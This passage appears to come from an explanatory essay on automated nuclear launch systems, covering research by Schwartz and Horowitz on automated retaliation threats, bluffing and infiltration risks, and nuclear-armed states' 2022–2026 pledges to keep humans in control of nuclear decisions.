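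Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, partly because nobody can bargain with it, and so acted to avoid the worst outcome. That would mean MPs disliked the uncertainty itself, since the two threats seemed equally likely on average to lead to nuclear use. Alternatively, an unprecedented automated threat may have given MPs a better excuse to give voters for abandoning Estonia.

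The automated threat also had a broader trigger. Putin's basic threat concerned attacks on Russian forces in Estonia, but the computer would react to any NATO missile launch or deployment of strike aircraft. Some of the added fear may therefore have come from the broader trigger rather than the absence of a human decision.

Schwartz and Horowitz also suggest that fear of an accident could make a target back down. However, they asked survey respondents about a mistaken launch happening even if NATO stayed out. If the risk remains after a target backs down, it gives the target little reason to back down, unless the target expects Russia to switch the system off once the crisis ends.

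### Bluffs and intruders

A real government could not be as certain as the participants were that a rival had automated its launch decisions. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, point out that a state would be unlikely to show a rival its launch software, because the rival might find a weakness in it. The state would also be tempted to bluff, because a successful bluff would bring the advantages of automation without the risks. A demonstration or public announcement might help convince the rival, whose own spies could also provide evidence.

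They argue that a claim of automation can work without being fully believed. In the earlier example, the target would back down if it thought the chance that the machine was real was above about 18 percent. But if it would lose 70 instead of 30 by backing down, as it might by abandoning an ally, it would have to be about 85 percent sure. Bluffs are therefore more likely to succeed when the stakes are minor, but a rival may also find it hard to believe that anyone would take such a risk over minor stakes.

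The possibility of infiltration can weaken an automated threat. If the target secretly thinks it has a three-in-four chance of disabling the machine, its estimate of the chance that the machine will fire drops from 80 percent to 20, and it defies the threat. Because of the cyber commitment problem, the target keeps its access secret, so the rival still expects it to give in. If the target has overestimated its exploit, the machine may fire, with no leader on the other side to hesitate first.

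Infiltration also adds ways for a war to start by mistake. An intruder who cut a system like Perimeter off from the leadership would satisfy one of its two conditions for releasing launch authority, and falsifying the sensor data as well would satisfy both. An official in a bunker might suspect tampering, but an automated system would detect it only if its designers had anticipated that kind of attack. Opaque machine-learning software would also make the tampering harder to find afterwards.

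Merely suspecting infiltration could change a government's behaviour. It might give more commanders authority to fire if it thought an intruder had disabled its automated retaliation system. If it thought an intruder could trigger the system, it might switch it off, which would be safer but would remove the threat of automated retaliation. A state targeted by that threat would also gain less safety by backing down if it feared that a third party might trigger the system anyway.

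### Which states would be tempted

Horowitz expects a state's confidence in its second-strike capability to matter most. The more certain a government is that it can retaliate, the less it gains from risky automation. In the predelegation example, likewise, a rival that already expected retaliation was unlikely to attack. He thinks this may explain why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear functions, and why North Korea or Pakistan might be more tempted by it.

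Russia has shown more interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons. In 2018 Putin described an underwater drone, later named Poseidon, that could carry a large nuclear warhead and in theory wait for years near an enemy's coast. Such a weapon might make retaliation more certain, but it would have no crew to respond to a fault or a confusing order.

The argument is plausible, but Horowitz accepts that there is little evidence yet on how states will use AI in nuclear systems. Perimeter fits the argument only if second-strike capability includes the ability to order a strike. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons, including many on submarines, and still feared that an attack on its leaders would prevent it from using them. A government with a large arsenal may therefore still find automation appealing if it does not trust its communications.

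The type of government could matter too. Horowitz suggests that autocrats may prefer machines to officers who might disobey an order or join a coup. AI could also reduce the number of people between the ruler and a launch. But the same rulers may be unwilling to let a machine act without them.

Beliefs about the technology also change over time. During an early hype period, people overrate a system and miss its errors. Disappointments or accidents then lead to a trust gap, in which people still doubt the system even though it has improved. With more experience, their expectations come closer to its real performance. During the American Civil War, Union generals were slow to adopt repeating rifles that already worked well, which probably hurt their army.

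In nuclear command, the hype period is more dangerous than the trust gap, because a government could give a warning or launch system more authority than it deserves. A trust gap is also risky, since officers might ignore software that had correctly identified a false alarm. Horowitz thinks a small trust gap could still be useful for missile warning, because it would encourage people to check. The danger would be greatest if a government doubted its ability to retaliate and had just become convinced that AI could solve the problem. A rival could help create that doubt by using AI to track the government's missile launchers.

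### What governments have promised

Most nuclear-armed states have publicly supported human control of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, updated in July 2026, compiles the main statements.

| State | Date | Position |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, France and United States | August 2022 | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
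| United States and China | November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| China | November 2025 | Humans take ultimate responsibility, and all relevant weapons stay under human control |
| India | February 2026 | Decisions on nuclear weapons stay under human control |
| United States | May 2026 | A human "in the loop" in all cases for informing and carrying out the president's decisions |
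| Russia | 2026 | Human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role", with strict oversight by top leaders |

Pakistan also supports the principle. The list includes no statement from Israel or North Korea.

The Trump administration's May 2026 report kept the main commitment made under Biden. Russia's position has changed more. Schwartz and Horowitz wrote in January 2026 that Russia had made no such pledge, but later that year Russia described its policy in a report for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its wording is still looser than the American version, because human judgment could play a decisive role in designing and switching on an automated system that then fired without further approval.

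When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, not just decisions about nuclear weapons, according to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (quoted in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, described the understanding as covering major military strikes and noted that neither side had explained how it would work.

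Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin there on 19 November. BNN Bloomberg's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) said the meeting might be either a turning point or a quickly forgotten photo opportunity. China's foreign ministry announced that the three had agreed to pursue dialogue on nuclear risks, according to EconoTimes' *Trump, Putin and Xi Commit to Nuclear-Risk Dialogue in Shenzhen* (2026).

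On 4 December, the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on every nuclear-armed state to keep its weapons under human control. Lederer (2026) reported in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

Perry World House noted in November 2026 that none of this amounts to a formal commitment to renounce launch by algorithm. Schwartz and Horowitz favour a binding multilateral ban. They concede that verifying compliance might be impossible, but think countries would face greater consequences for cheating if they had made a formal promise and written it into their laws.

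### What the promises leave out

A state that promises human control can still use launch on warning and predelegation, because a person makes the decision in both. Even Perimeter might be consistent with that promise, if the official in the bunker was free to refuse.

Governments also disagree about what human control means. The US Defense Department has described a human as "in the loop" if a weapon needs a person to select and authorise its targets, and "on the loop" if a person can only step in to stop it. A state could call both human control, although giving a person a few minutes to stop a launch offers much less protection than requiring a person to approve it. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds no shared understanding of these terms. Russia has said it opposes the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements because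 the phrase has no clear legal definition.

The largest gap is that promises of human control over the final decision do not cover AI used for warning and advice. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, described AI as "now integral" to its mission because it helps analyse large amounts of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). A president could receive a false warning from one program and a list of responses from another, order a launch, and still comply with the Biden–Xi statement. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation likewise warns that false alarms from AI early-warning systems remain a danger despite such promises.

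The American, British and French statement of 2022 goes further, since it covers actions critical to "informing" a decision as well as carrying it out. That should include an officer's assessment of a missile warning. But the statement does not specify how much the officer must do, so an officer who approved a machine's assessment without looking at the sensor data would still be involved.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) proposes talks on automated "firebreaks" that would stop AI systems from taking actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. It also recommends that states move away from plans for prompt retaliation, which would give the human in the loop more time to think. Horowitz suggests agreements on human involvement in early warning. Such an agreement could require every warning centre to keep a direct sensor feed that bypasses the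 software. A rival would have trouble verifying this, but a state that kept the feed would be less likely to launch by mistake even if no other state did.
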